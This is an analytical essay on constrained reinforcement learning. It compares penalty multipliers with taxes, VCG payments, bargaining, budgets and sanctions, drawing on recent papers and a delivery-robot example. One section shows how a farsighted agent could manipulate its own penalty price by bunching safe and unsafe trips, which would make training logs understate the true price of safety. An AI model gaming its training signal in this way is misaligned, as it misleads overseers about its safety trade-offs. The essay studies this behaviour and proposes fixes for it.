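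### Why honest reports need payments

Suppose a city official must choose the robot's route. The owner values the three routes at 6, 9 and 10, and a bystander suffers harm worth 4 per unit of cost. The official wants the route with the highest total value.

| Route | Owner | Bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Medium | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| Fast | 10 | −4 | 6 |

The medium route is best, but the official can't see these numbers and has to ask for them. If no money changes hands, the owner can claim that the fast route is worth 15. The fast route's reported total is then 11, so the official chooses it and the owner gets a value of 10 instead of 9. The bystander can respond by claiming harm of 20 per unit, which makes the slow route look best, so the outcome depends on who exaggerates more.

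A better voting rule doesn't solve this. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that under any rule that picks a winner from everyone's rankings without using chance, either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting. The theorem holds when at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Nobody gains by misreporting in a majority vote between two routes, but the theorem applies with three. Gibbard's result also covers procedures in which voters grade the options instead of ranking them.

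On this street, the official already knows that the owner prefers speed and the bystander prefers quiet. The official still needs to know how strongly each of them feels, and without payments, either can exaggerate at no cost.

Payments help because people then have preferences over combinations of route and payment, rather than over routes alone. Economists call these preferences quasi-linear when a person's utility is the value of the outcome minus the money they pay. Such a person may value the routes in any way, but always prefers to keep more money and values a unit of money equally on every route. These conditions heavily restrict preferences over the combinations, so the theorem, which assumes unrestricted preferences, no longer applies.

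### Groves and Clarke payments

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard payments between 1961 and 1973, and the resulting schemes are often called VCG mechanisms after their initials. Each participant i reports a value v̂_i(a) for every outcome a. The rule picks the outcome a* with the highest reported total. In Groves's general form, participant i then pays:

p_i = b_i − Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(a*)

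The baseline b_i can be any number that depends only on the other participants' reports.

To see why honesty is best, let v_i be participant i's true value. After the payment, i's utility is v_i(a*) + Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(a*) − b_i. Participant i's report cannot change b_i, so i wants the outcome that maximises v_i plus the others' reported values. The rule picks the outcome that maximises v̂_i plus the others' reported values. If i reports truthfully, the two sums are the same, so the rule picks the outcome i wants. No other report can do better, even if everyone else is lying.

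Clarke's version sets b_i to the highest total the others could have reached if i's wishes were ignored. Each participant then pays the loss that their presence causes the others. The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, is a special case because the runner-up would have won the item if the winner had been absent.

In the robot example, the bystander alone would choose the slow route and suffer no harm. When the owner's wishes are included, the rule picks the medium route and the bystander loses 2, so the owner pays 2 and keeps 7. This payment equals the Pigouvian charge of 4 per unit on half a unit of cost. If the owner falsely reports a value of 15 for the fast route, the rule picks that route and the payment rises to 4. The owner's true value is still 10, so the lie leaves the owner with 6 instead of 7.

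The Clarke payment also works in a case where a flat tax fails. In the earlier comparison of taxes and budgets, the fast route came to earn 11.5 but did 12 of harm, because near misses beyond an average of 0.5 per trip were much worse than the first ones. A flat tax of 4 left 7.5 for the fast route, against 7 for the medium one, so the robot took the fast route. The Clarke payment for the fast route is 12, because the bystander has reported a value for every route instead of a single rate, so the owner chooses the medium route.

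With the original numbers, the bystander oddly has to pay as well. Without the bystander, the owner would take the fast route and get 10. With the bystander's wishes included, the owner gets 9, so the bystander pays 1 on top of suffering 2. This payment discourages the bystander from exaggerating the harm. Claiming harm of 20 per unit would secure the slow route but raise the payment to 4, leaving the bystander at −4 instead of −3. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, find the same oddity in a sale between two people, where Clarke's rule makes a seller pay to keep something they already own. Clarke's rule guarantees that nobody loses by taking part only if all the values are zero or more, and some of the bystander's are negative.

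One of their remedies is to choose baselines so that nobody pays anything when the status quo continues. If the slow route is the status quo, the owner still pays 2 for the medium route, but the bystander now receives 3. Both end up 1 better off than before, and honesty is still best for both. The official takes in 2 and pays out 3, so the city has to subsidise the scheme by 1.

### Learning agents that pay for the harm they do

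The analogy between learned prices and mechanism design is strongest in systems of several learning agents, where researchers have built in payments of this kind.

The planner in *LOPT* is itself a reinforcement learning agent, and its reward is the sum of everyone's rewards. It sees the whole state of the environment and everything the agents do. For each agent it sets a tax rate θ_i, which takes a share of the agent's reward, and an allowance rate δ_i, which gives the agent a share of the pooled tax. Agent i then trains on:

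r_i − θ_i r_i + δ_i Σ_j θ_j r_j

In the experiments, a "bank" holds taxes that the planner has not yet paid out, and an extra term in the planner's training objective penalises any gap between taxes and allowances.

In one test, Escape Room, an agent receives a reward of 10 for opening a door, but only while enough other agents hold a lever. Moving to the lever carries a penalty of 1 and no reward. The best total reward is 9 when one of two agents must pull the lever, and 8 when two of three must (the paper prints the two figures in the opposite order). Ordinary policy-gradient agents failed completely because each waited for another agent to pull the lever. Agents that could learn to reward one another came close to the best total but sometimes betrayed each other. With LOPT's taxes, the agents reached the best total and finished in one step.

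The other test, Cleanup, gives an agent a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the water supply, and cleaning earns no reward. In a game with five agents, one became a full-time cleaner, two only harvested, and two did some of each. The planner taxed the harvesters heavily and gave the cleaner a large allowance. LOPT also came close to the best total reward in two-agent games on small maps. Several rival methods did well on the smaller map but badly on the larger one.

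The theory behind these results is weaker than the experiments. LOPT's proof that a welfare-maximising planner arrives at something "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal tax ignores the agents' influence on one another, which matters a lot in a social dilemma. The definition of the optimal tax is also questionable. It charges an agent for the whole fall in total reward when that agent departs from the best joint plan, and this total includes the agent's own gain. Suppose a selfish move earns an agent 3 and costs the others 4. Total reward falls by 1, and a charge of 1 still leaves the agent 2 better off. Under a Groves payment, the agent would be charged 4, which deters the move. The trained planner doesn't have to follow the formula, because it searches for whatever rates raise total reward. This may be why it works.

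LOPT resembles mechanism design only in part, because its planner observes every reward directly and the agents report nothing they could lie about. In Ng and colleagues' protocol, by contrast, every agent reports a value for each possible joint action at each step. A VCG mechanism picks the joint action with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the Clarke amount out of its reward. An agent's reported value must also account for the future, so it equals the agent's expected later rewards minus its expected later payments.

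Their factory example shows how this works over time. A factory can make one unit now and one next period. Three customers value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and the third arrives a period late. The first two customers get the units, in either order, and each pays 60 for the harm of crowding out the late customer, who would have gained that much from a unit. Their net gains are 40 and 20.

Ng and colleagues prove that honest reports are best in this protocol if all the other agents are honest too and every agent fully understands the environment. This is a weaker result than Groves's. In another of their examples, two agents stand at a tunnel that has room for one, with treasure at the far end worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first goes in, pays 90 and gains 10. If the first instead subtracts the payment it expects and reports 10, while the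 second still reports 90, the second gets the treasure and pays only 10, even though the first values it more.

Ng and colleagues point to research on agents that have to discover their own values by trial and error, which makes even approximate truthfulness in the long run harder to achieve. They also describe a scheme in which the operator of the mechanism does the learning. The operator first explores the environment widely, because Clarke's baseline requires an estimate, for each agent, of how well the others would do without it. The operator's total shortfall from the ideal mechanism over T episodes grows no faster than T^{2/3}, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

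They also argue that such payments could restrain an AI system that converts everything into paperclips. As the paperclips pile up, other agents would place a higher value on stopping production, until the mechanism stopped it. They concede that this needs a fairly level playing field. A VCG mechanism compares values without rescaling them, so an owner who truly values the fast route at 1,000 gets it and pays 4. A trained agent's values come from its reward function, and the designer could have multiplied every number in that function by a hundred.

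A different approach lets the parties bargain. Ronald Coase argued that if somebody clearly holds the right to pollute or to be free of pollution, and transaction costs are low, the parties will agree on the efficient outcome. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, ask whether this still holds when neither party knows its own payoffs at the start. In their model, an upstream player's choice affects both players' rewards, while a downstream player's choice affects only its own. If the upstream player learns to serve its own interest, and that conflicts with the common interest, the loss in total welfare grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever strategy the downstream player uses.

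Scheid and colleagues then let the downstream player offer money for a particular upstream action. The smallest offer that works is the difference between the upstream player's best reward and its reward from that action. Their algorithm finds these offers by binary search. It makes the same offer for a long batch of rounds, counts how often the upstream player accepts, and raises or lowers the offer. Once it has an offer for every action, the downstream player runs a standard learning algorithm on its own rewards minus the offers. When the upstream player uses a common learning rule, the welfare loss after T rounds grows roughly as T^{3/4}, so the average loss per round again shrinks toward zero. In a simulation with two firms, ten output levels and five million rounds, the upstream firm's private optimum was level 5 and the social optimum was level 8. With payments, the firms converged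 on the social optimum.

For the robot, the smallest offers are 1 for the medium route and 4 for the slow one. The bystander does best to pay 1, which cuts the harm from 4 to 2. The bystander also paid 1 under Clarke's rule, but here the payment goes to the owner.

The binary search works only because the upstream player doesn't act strategically. Scheid and colleagues assume that, within a batch, it learns to accept any offer that benefits it. An owner who saw what the bystander was doing could reject every offer below 1.9, and the bystander would record 1.9 as the price, since it gains from any deal that costs it less than 2. They cite a study of Danish farmers and waterworks in which bargaining failed to produce the efficient result, partly because of this sort of strategic behaviour.

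### A single agent and its penalty

Most constrained reinforcement learning trains one agent. Ng and colleagues note that VCG payments are zero with one agent, because no one else can lose anything. The robot's penalty λc is not zero, so it can be a Clarke payment only if someone else's losses are counted.

A second participant can be imagined who loses λ for each unit of cost and reports this loss truthfully. This participant would be best off at zero cost, so the robot's Clarke payment is exactly λc. At λ = 4, the imaginary participant's losses equal the bystander's. At λ = 6, which the budget of 0.25 requires, the participant loses 50% more than the bystander, and the excess comes entirely from the budget.

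Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, use essentially this construction. Their planner repeatedly gives a resource, such as GPU time, to one of several agents while keeping total consumption under a long-term limit. An agent's score is its reported value minus λ times what it would consume. The agent with the highest score wins and pays λ times its own consumption plus the highest score among its rivals. With λ held fixed, an agent that cares only about the current round does best by reporting honestly. If there are no rivals and an unused resource scores zero, the payment is λc, where c is the agent's consumption.

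A fixed penalty on one agent therefore has the algebraic form of a Clarke payment, but it may not do the same job. Groves payments are designed to get agents to reveal private information, and a trained robot has very little. The designer wrote its reward function, and the training program computes r and c at every step, so nobody has to ask the robot what the fast route is worth. Whether c measures the harm correctly is a separate problem.

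Nobody knows the reward-cost frontier at the start of training, but the robot's behaviour reveals some of it. If the robot takes the medium route at a price of 4, that route must earn at least 2 more reward than the slow route, and the fast route must earn at most 2 more than the medium one. A factory's response to a pollution tax reveals its costs in the same way, without any report. This is a real similarity, but it supports the comparison with a tax at least as well as the comparison with a Groves payment.

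The bystander has private information about the harm and takes no part in training. A designer who wanted honest figures could run a Groves mechanism among the people affected before training begins, and use the result to set the penalty, since it would supply the h that a Pigouvian charge needs. This would also bring in the usual weaknesses of these mechanisms, such as collusion. Suppose two bystanders each suffer 2 per unit of cost instead of one suffering 4. If both are honest, the medium route wins, and each suffers 1 and pays nothing. If both claim harm of 20 per unit, the slow route wins, and under Clarke's rule they still pay nothing, because either claim alone would have been enough to select it. They gain by exaggerating together, though neither could gain by doing so alone. Ng and colleagues describe a variant that resists collusion.

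It is also doubtful that the penalty works like a payment by the robot. The truthfulness proof treats v_i as fixed, so the owner who pays 2 still prefers the fast route and would return to it if the charge were removed. In training, the algorithm uses r − λc to change the policy. The robot loses no money, but it becomes more likely to take the medium route. Training with a penalty is therefore closer to setting the owner's preferences than to charging the owner.

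The comparison with payments is fair for a system that looks up the current λ and plans afresh each time it acts, like the graph-search agents in CLAUSE, whose operators can change the prices without retraining. Such a system maximises r − λc, which is quasi-linear by construction, so it chooses as a taxed owner would. The comparison is less convincing for a policy that has only been shaped by past penalties and does not take a price as input when it acts.

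No one receives the penalties in constrained reinforcement learning. Payments also go to no one in the money-burning setting that Dai and colleagues study, where the planner can't return them to the agents, and Ng and colleagues subtract payments from total welfare in their main protocol. Burnt payments are a real loss to people, but penalties in constrained reinforcement learning are not a loss, because the designer's objective is J_r and the penalty exists only inside the training program. The designer can therefore use penalties that would be ruinous as real charges.

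Nothing in training corresponds to voluntary participation either. A delivery company can refuse to join a scheme, so mechanism designers usually have to make everyone at least as well off as they would be outside it. The robot can't refuse to be trained. The closest it can come is to take an action that ends the task. If the city closed the slow route, a robot that could stay in its depot for a score of 0 would do so once λ passed 18, because the medium route's penalty would then exceed its reward of 9. That option limits what a high price can achieve, but the designer doesn't have to offer the robot anything better.

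### An agent that moves its own price

Under Groves's rule, a participant's report affects their payment only by changing the outcome. The owner who gets the medium route pays 2 after reporting a value of 9 for it, and would pay the same after reporting 12. Dual ascent lacks this property because it computes the next λ from the agent's own cost, so the robot's behaviour today changes tomorrow's penalty for the same route.

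Suppose the budget is 0.25, the step size is 1, λ starts at 6 and changes after every trip, and the robot makes sixteen trips. A robot that takes each price as given, and chooses the slow route in a tie, alternates between the slow and medium routes. Each slow trip lowers λ to 5.75, and each medium trip raises it back to 6. Each of the eight medium trips incurs a penalty of 2.875, and the robot's total reward after penalties is 97.

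A robot that plans ahead can do better by taking the slow route eight times in a row. This lowers λ to 4. It then takes the medium route eight times while λ climbs back to 6, and pays much less for the same near misses:

| | Alternating | Eight slow, then eight medium |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before penalties | 120 | 120 |
| Average cost per trip | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average λ | 5.875 | 5 |
| Net of λc | 97 | 100.5 |
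| Net of λ(c − d) | 120.5 | 120.5 |

The last row shows that the advantage disappears if the training program charges λ(c − d) instead of λc. The extra term λd makes no difference when the price λ is fixed. But when the robot can influence λ, lowering it also reduces λd, the value of the robot's free allowance.

A short calculation shows why the two effects cancel. Squaring the update λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(c_t − d), which holds as long as λ stays above zero, and summing over T rounds gives:

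Σ λ_t(c_t − d) = (λ_T² − λ_0²)/(2η) − (η/2) Σ (c_t − d)²

If λ ends where it began, the first term on the right is zero. The second depends on which routes the robot took, not on their order. Any two schedules with the same trips therefore incur the same total penalty, and the robot gains nothing by bunching them. Similarly, in a market for pollution permits, a factory that has to buy every permit wants a low price, but one that already owns as many permits as it uses has no reason to care about the price.

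Under the ordinary charge, the robot's scheme does little damage. The robot earns the same reward as before at the same average cost, and the bound on excess cost still applies because it holds however the agent behaves. λ starts and ends at 6, so the total excess is zero. The near misses are clustered in eight medium trips, which would matter if a bad week harmed pedestrians more than the same number of near misses spread over a month. The scheme also makes the average λ in the training log a misleading measure of the shadow price. That average is 5, but the true shadow price is 6, so someone relying on the log would undervalue a looser budget.

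Manipulating the price does more damage when there are several agents, because it also changes who gets the resource. Dai and colleagues separate two effects of a false report. It directly affects who wins the current round, which VCG-style payments deal with. It also has an indirect effect through consumption, which moves λ and so changes every later round. An agent can consume less now to lower the price in later rounds, and payments that are correct for a single round don't prevent this. In the paper's simulations of 1,000-round games, agents that learned how to report under the standard primal-dual method ended up misreporting, and the resource often went to the wrong agent.

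In their remedy, the planner freezes λ for a block of rounds, so an agent has to keep misreporting throughout the block to influence the next price. In a few random rounds, the planner also ignores the scores, picks an agent and a price at random, and sells if the agent's report is at least that price. An agent who habitually overstates will then sometimes pay more than the resource is worth to them, and one who understates will miss bargains. They also assume that agents value future gains less than present ones.

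Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends a lot on how impatient the agent is. The shortest version for the robot is two slow trips followed by two medium ones. Compared with alternating, the robot loses 0.125 on the second trip and gains 0.25 on the third, so it comes out ahead only if it values each trip more than half as much as the one before. Freezing λ makes an agent wait longer for the gain, which deters an impatient agent but may only delay a patient one.

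With these changes, Dai and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which nearly all reports are close to honest and consumption never exceeds the limit. Over T rounds, a simple version loses total value of order T^{2/3} compared with the best allocation in hindsight. A more elaborate version, which predicts consumption before setting each price, reduces the loss to about √T, and no method can improve on that order even when every agent is honest. The proof doesn't show that agents will find this equilibrium, although the learning agents in the simulations did report almost honestly.

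A robot trained in the ordinary way is unlikely to discover the scheme. Each policy update treats λ as a constant, so the algorithm credits a slow trip with its reward of 6 but not with lowering the penalty on later near misses. To learn the scheme, the robot would have to maximise a total that spans several changes of λ, and it would need some way to track λ, such as a count of recent trips. A system that keeps adjusting λ during one long deployment could meet both conditions. The gain from bunching, 3.5 in the example, shrinks in proportion to the step size η. But it also grows roughly with the square of the block length, so a robot that gives enough weight to distant rewards could make up for a small η by using longer blocks.

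## The view that limits come first and multipliers only enforce them

Engineers often know how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable but not what a unit of it is worth in reward, which they would need to know to set λ as a tax or a payment. For example, an operator may insist that a delivery robot average no more than one near miss in four trips without knowing how many deliveries a near miss is worth. On this view, the designer's real decision is the budget, and the multiplier is whatever number training needs to meet it.

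OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for safe training, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the start. If trips pay well enough, the car can collide often and still earn more than it pays in fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

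### The case for starting from a limit

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) makes the same complaint. For the three-route robot, every λ between 2 and 6 gives an average cost of 0.5, and just above 6 the cost drops to 0. A designer who wanted 0.25 could not have predicted this drop without already knowing the rewards and costs of all three routes.

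Limits also carry over better from one task to another. Ray and colleagues give the example of a rule against striking a human, which applies whatever the agent is building. Suppose a new contract doubles the robot's reward on every route. The budget of 0.25 can stay the same, but λ* rises from 6 to 12. If the designer kept the old price of 6, the robot would choose the medium route, which would score 15, against 12 for the slow route and 14 for the fast one. It would then have twice as many near misses as the budget allows.

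Their most distinctive argument is that safety requirements generally have a saturation point. Once the agent meets the requirement, reducing the cost further no longer makes it meaningfully safer. For example, if a robot arm's joint can safely bear a load of 50 units, an arm that never exceeds 30 is no safer in practice than one that never exceeds 40. A fixed penalty on load would still make the arm give up reward to lower its maximum load from 40 to 30. In the tax view's terms, the argument claims that harm stays flat up to the limit and rises steeply after it, which is the case where Weitzman's comparison favours quantities over prices.

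The claim that safety is saturated once the limit is met suits loads on a joint better than near misses, since each near miss frightens somebody. Ray and colleagues don't treat safety as fully saturated in their scoring rules either. They rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, which is a strict form of the limit-first view. But if two compliant agents earn the same reward, they favour the one with the lower average cost over all of training, because fewer unsafe things happened.

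### Tuning and accountability

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the case to deep learning in general. They argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. They give a counterexample in which no fixed penalty produces the required result, and two arguments that apply even when a suitable penalty exists.

Penalties are slow to tune. A penalty weight sets the rate at which one objective trades off against another but doesn't fix the resulting level of either, so the designer has to train the model, look at the result and train again. In one example, a neural network has to drop at least half of its parameters. Finding a suitable weight by repeated halving takes seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one.

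In another example, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried twenty penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The fourteen smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same twenty values as step sizes for dual ascent, and fifteen of them hit the target. The other five were too small to reach it in the time allowed. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the nearest penalty weight. They concede that a finer search might find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that works, so the experiment shows only that any workable range is narrow.

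This argument assumes that the designer has a limit but no price. A designer who knew that each near miss does 4 units of harm would set the penalty to 4 and train once, without any tuning. Penalties take work to tune because designers usually don't know the price, which isn't a flaw in penalties themselves.

The second argument is that a stated limit improves accountability, because other people can check whether the model meets it. Suppose a company requires its chatbot to give no unsafe replies, and an engineer lowers the penalty on them from 5 to 4. The engineer has relaxed the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. Raising the permitted rate of unsafe replies from 0 to 1% would be hard to mistake for routine tuning. I expect this to matter most where a regulator or customer can see the limit.

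 The protection is also incomplete, because a company can narrow its definition of an unsafe reply and leave the stated limit untouched.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. They also accept that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data, but note that penalties have the same weakness.

### Two ways to enforce a limit

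Reward constrained policy optimisation, which Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor published in 2019, puts the penalty directly into the reward, so the agent trains on r − λc. λ changes more slowly than the policy. PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues tested in the same year, keeps separate critics for reward and cost, and applies λ only when it combines their estimates to score each action.

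*Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) explains why separate critics for reward and cost help. If the robot expects a reward of 9 and a cost of 0.5 from some state, that state is worth 7 at λ = 4 and 6 at λ = 6. A single critic that has learned the value 7 is therefore wrong as soon as λ changes. With separate critics, both estimates stay correct and the program only has to recombine them. In simulations with two agents, this change shortened the time to reach a safe policy.

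Both methods raise the price only after the agent has overspent. Joshua Achiam and his co-authors designed the method in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, to keep the agent near its limit during training as well. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its cost.
2. Estimate how reward and cost would change if the policy changed slightly.
3. Consider only policies within a small distance δ of the current one, and choose the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is at most d.
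4. Shorten the step if the new policy fails a check against the data.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimates match the true reward and cost, and their slopes, at the current policy, so they are most reliable near it. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two policies distribute their actions. To solve step 3 quickly, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions and the distance as a quadratic, according to *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024).

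The robot makes a convenient example if we replace the distance with a simpler rule, that each update may change the route on at most a tenth of trips. Suppose the budget is 0.25 and the robot starts with the slow route on 80% of trips and the medium route on the rest:

| Update | Slow | Medium | Fast | Cost | Reward | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 | 6.6 | none |
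| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.25 | 7.3 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0.25 | 7.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 7.5 | 4 to 6 |

The robot reaches the best mixture in four updates and never exceeds the budget, whereas under dual ascent it exceeded the same budget in each of the first eighteen rounds. The last column gives the extra reward a slightly larger budget would have allowed in that update. A fifth update would leave the policy unchanged, with an implied price of 6, which is λ*. CPO calculates a price like this from scratch at every update and then discards it, so the multiplier is a by-product here.

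The robot's rewards and costs are exactly linear in its route choices, so its estimates are exact. In harder problems they are not, and CPO's guarantee allows for the error:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee can be very loose when γ is close to 1.

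In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared the methods on eighteen simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of the reward of an unconstrained agent and took 2.6% as many unsafe steps beyond the limit. CPO earned 78% of the reward but took 59% as many unsafe steps beyond the limit. They attributed this to CPO's approximation errors, and noted that the result contradicted the 2017 paper, in which CPO had enforced limits better than Lagrangian methods.

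These early results come from three runs per task with hand-tuned settings and are now mainly of historical interest. They do show that an agent can meet a limit and still perform poorly. With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept costs low but earned essentially no reward. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit from 25 to 0 and found that Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward because training became unstable.

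### What a limit on the average permits

A limit of 25 allows the agent to be unsafe for 2.5% of its steps. *ROSARL* (2023) objects that the large limits in common use can leave violations unacceptably frequent. A smaller limit would reduce their number, but Tabas and colleagues show that any limit on expected cost bounds neither the probability of a violation nor its severity, since an average gives little information about the extremes.

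Suppose the cost now measures severity, so that a mild near miss costs 1 and a serious collision costs 100. One robot incurs a cost of 0.25 on every trip. A second has one serious collision in 400 trips and is otherwise perfect. A third incurs a cost of 2 on one trip in ten. Four kinds of limit sort these robots differently:

| Limit | Steady 0.25 | 100 once in 400 trips | 2 once in ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
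| Average cost at most 0.25 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At most 1% of trips cost more than 1 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Worst 1% of trips average at most 5 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| No trip costs more than 1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The limit on the average allows one serious collision if the other 399 trips are safe. The second limit is a chance constraint, which restricts how often bad trips happen but not how bad they are. The third restricts the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst cases. In this example the worst 1% is four trips in every 400, and one of them costs 100, so their average is 25. Only the last limit rules out every bad trip, and it may be impossible to meet when outcomes are random.

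The averaging problem gets worse when the cost can be negative. Tabas and colleagues study several agents that share a safety constraint, written as a function C that is zero or below in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The obvious penalty is λC, the multiplier times the constraint value. In their simulation, two agents each move around a square with coordinates between −1 and 1, and C is the sum of all four coordinates. The agents cannot both reach their targets without making C positive.

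With this penalty, a state where C is −2 cancels a state where C is +2, so the pair could spend half its time in each and still satisfy the constraint. Tabas and colleagues call this a weak notion of safety, and they fix it by changing the penalty but not the algorithm. To keep the probability that C reaches some level δ at or below β, they replace C with a signal that is 1 − β when C is at least δ and −β otherwise. If the average of this signal is zero or less, C reaches δ at most a fraction β of the time.

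For tail risk, the modified penalty applies only to the part of C above a chosen level α, and the average of that part must stay below η. The average of C over the worst tenth of states is then at most α + 10η. In the simulations, the first change brought the agents to the target probability sooner. The second change brought the bound on tail risk down to its target, whereas the original penalty made the agents give up reward to be safer than the target required. The original penalty therefore controls tail risk poorly, whether by leaving it too high or by reducing it more than necessary.

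These guarantees still concern the near future, because discounting gives early states more weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps ahead counts less than a hundredth as much as one now.

### A multiplier for every state

The strictest approach sets a limit in every state, and each state s then needs its own multiplier λ(s). Complementary slackness applies state by state. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, who use such multipliers for motorway driving, describe the pattern:

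| State | Optimal multiplier |
|---|---|
| Safe, with room to spare | Zero |
| On the boundary of safety | Finite |
| No action can keep the car safe | Infinite |

A car on an empty road doesn't need a price to keep it safe, so λ(s) is zero. At the shortest distance from which the car can still stop behind a lorry, the limit binds and λ(s) is finite. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second ten metres behind a stationary lorry, it will violate the limit whatever it does, so every round of dual ascent raises λ(s), without end. Fischer and colleagues treat any multiplier above a set threshold as infinite.

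Multipliers that enforce a limit in every state lose the main economic advantage of a tax. A uniform charge led the robot to avoid near misses in the old town, where doing so gave up little reward, and accept them in the suburbs. A limit in every state forbids that trade-off, so the price varies from place to place. An infinite multiplier is hardly a price, since no reward is large enough to offset it.

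Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single multiplier tends to make an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so they train a neural network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. Earlier networks of this kind were unstable. Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raised it in safe states nearby, and the network could lose the learned multiplier for a hazard that the agent had stopped visiting.

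Let F(s) be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps after state s. With a limit of zero, their method repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy with a penalty of λ(s)F(s) + (ρ/2)F(s)², where ρ is a positive number. The charge for a little more F is then λ(s) + ρF(s), which rises as soon as F does, before λ(s) has moved.
2. Calculate a target for each multiplier, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).
3. Train the network to predict these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning.
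4. If violations are still too large, raise ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

Since F(s) is never negative, these targets are never below the current multipliers. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax the limit to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. That limit allows, for example, a state from which the agent has about a one in ten chance of a single unsafe step soon after. So even a limit applied in every state usually constrains only an expectation.

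Tests of the new method covered eight simulated tasks, with five runs each. Agents with a single multiplier, or with an earlier kind of multiplier network, oscillated strongly. PID updates, which treat the multiplier as a control problem, made training steadier but often lowered the reward. The new method had the best overall balance of reward and cost. Its multipliers also made physical sense. As an agent moved faster, the multiplier rose around obstacles, because the agent needed more room to brake, and fell inside them, because the agent would leave sooner.

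The proof that the multipliers converge assumes that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent the required functions exactly. Zhang and colleagues say they need the assumption about reward and cost because the usual way of making the problem convex is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints. The experiments provide better evidence that the method works with real neural networks than the proof does.

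### Prices and sanctions

Law has long distinguished between charging for behaviour and forbidding it. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as a payment for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. He advised lawmakers to use prices when they can measure the harm an act does but don't know how much of the act to allow, and sanctions when they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm of departing from it. A designer who knows how much unsafe behaviour to allow, but not how much reward would justify more of it, is in the second position.

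Prices and sanctions also create different incentives, because a price rises steadily with the activity, while a sanction jumps at the legal line. If drivers face a heavy fine above 50 kilometres an hour, many will drive just under 50. They will slow down a lot if the limit drops to 40, but doubling a fine that already deters them will hardly change their speed.

By this test the robot faces a price. At λ = 6 it is penalised from its first near miss, and the rate stays the same when its average passes 0.25. A sanction would impose no penalty up to an average of 0.25 and a penalty of κ for each unit above it. For any κ above 6, the robot's best policy is then the even mixture of slow and medium routes, which keeps it at the limit, as Cooter's drivers do. Raising κ further makes no difference. The drawback is that the program has to apply this penalty to an average over many trips, so it can't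 just adjust the reward by a fixed amount for each near miss. Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism penalties that apply only to violations.

Harsher sanctions can keep an agent from learning its task. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of video-game tasks, has a hard setting in which any unsafe act, such as touching lava, ends the episode, forfeits all rewards and adds a large cost. In this setting, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward because it avoided the risks it needed to take to learn the task.

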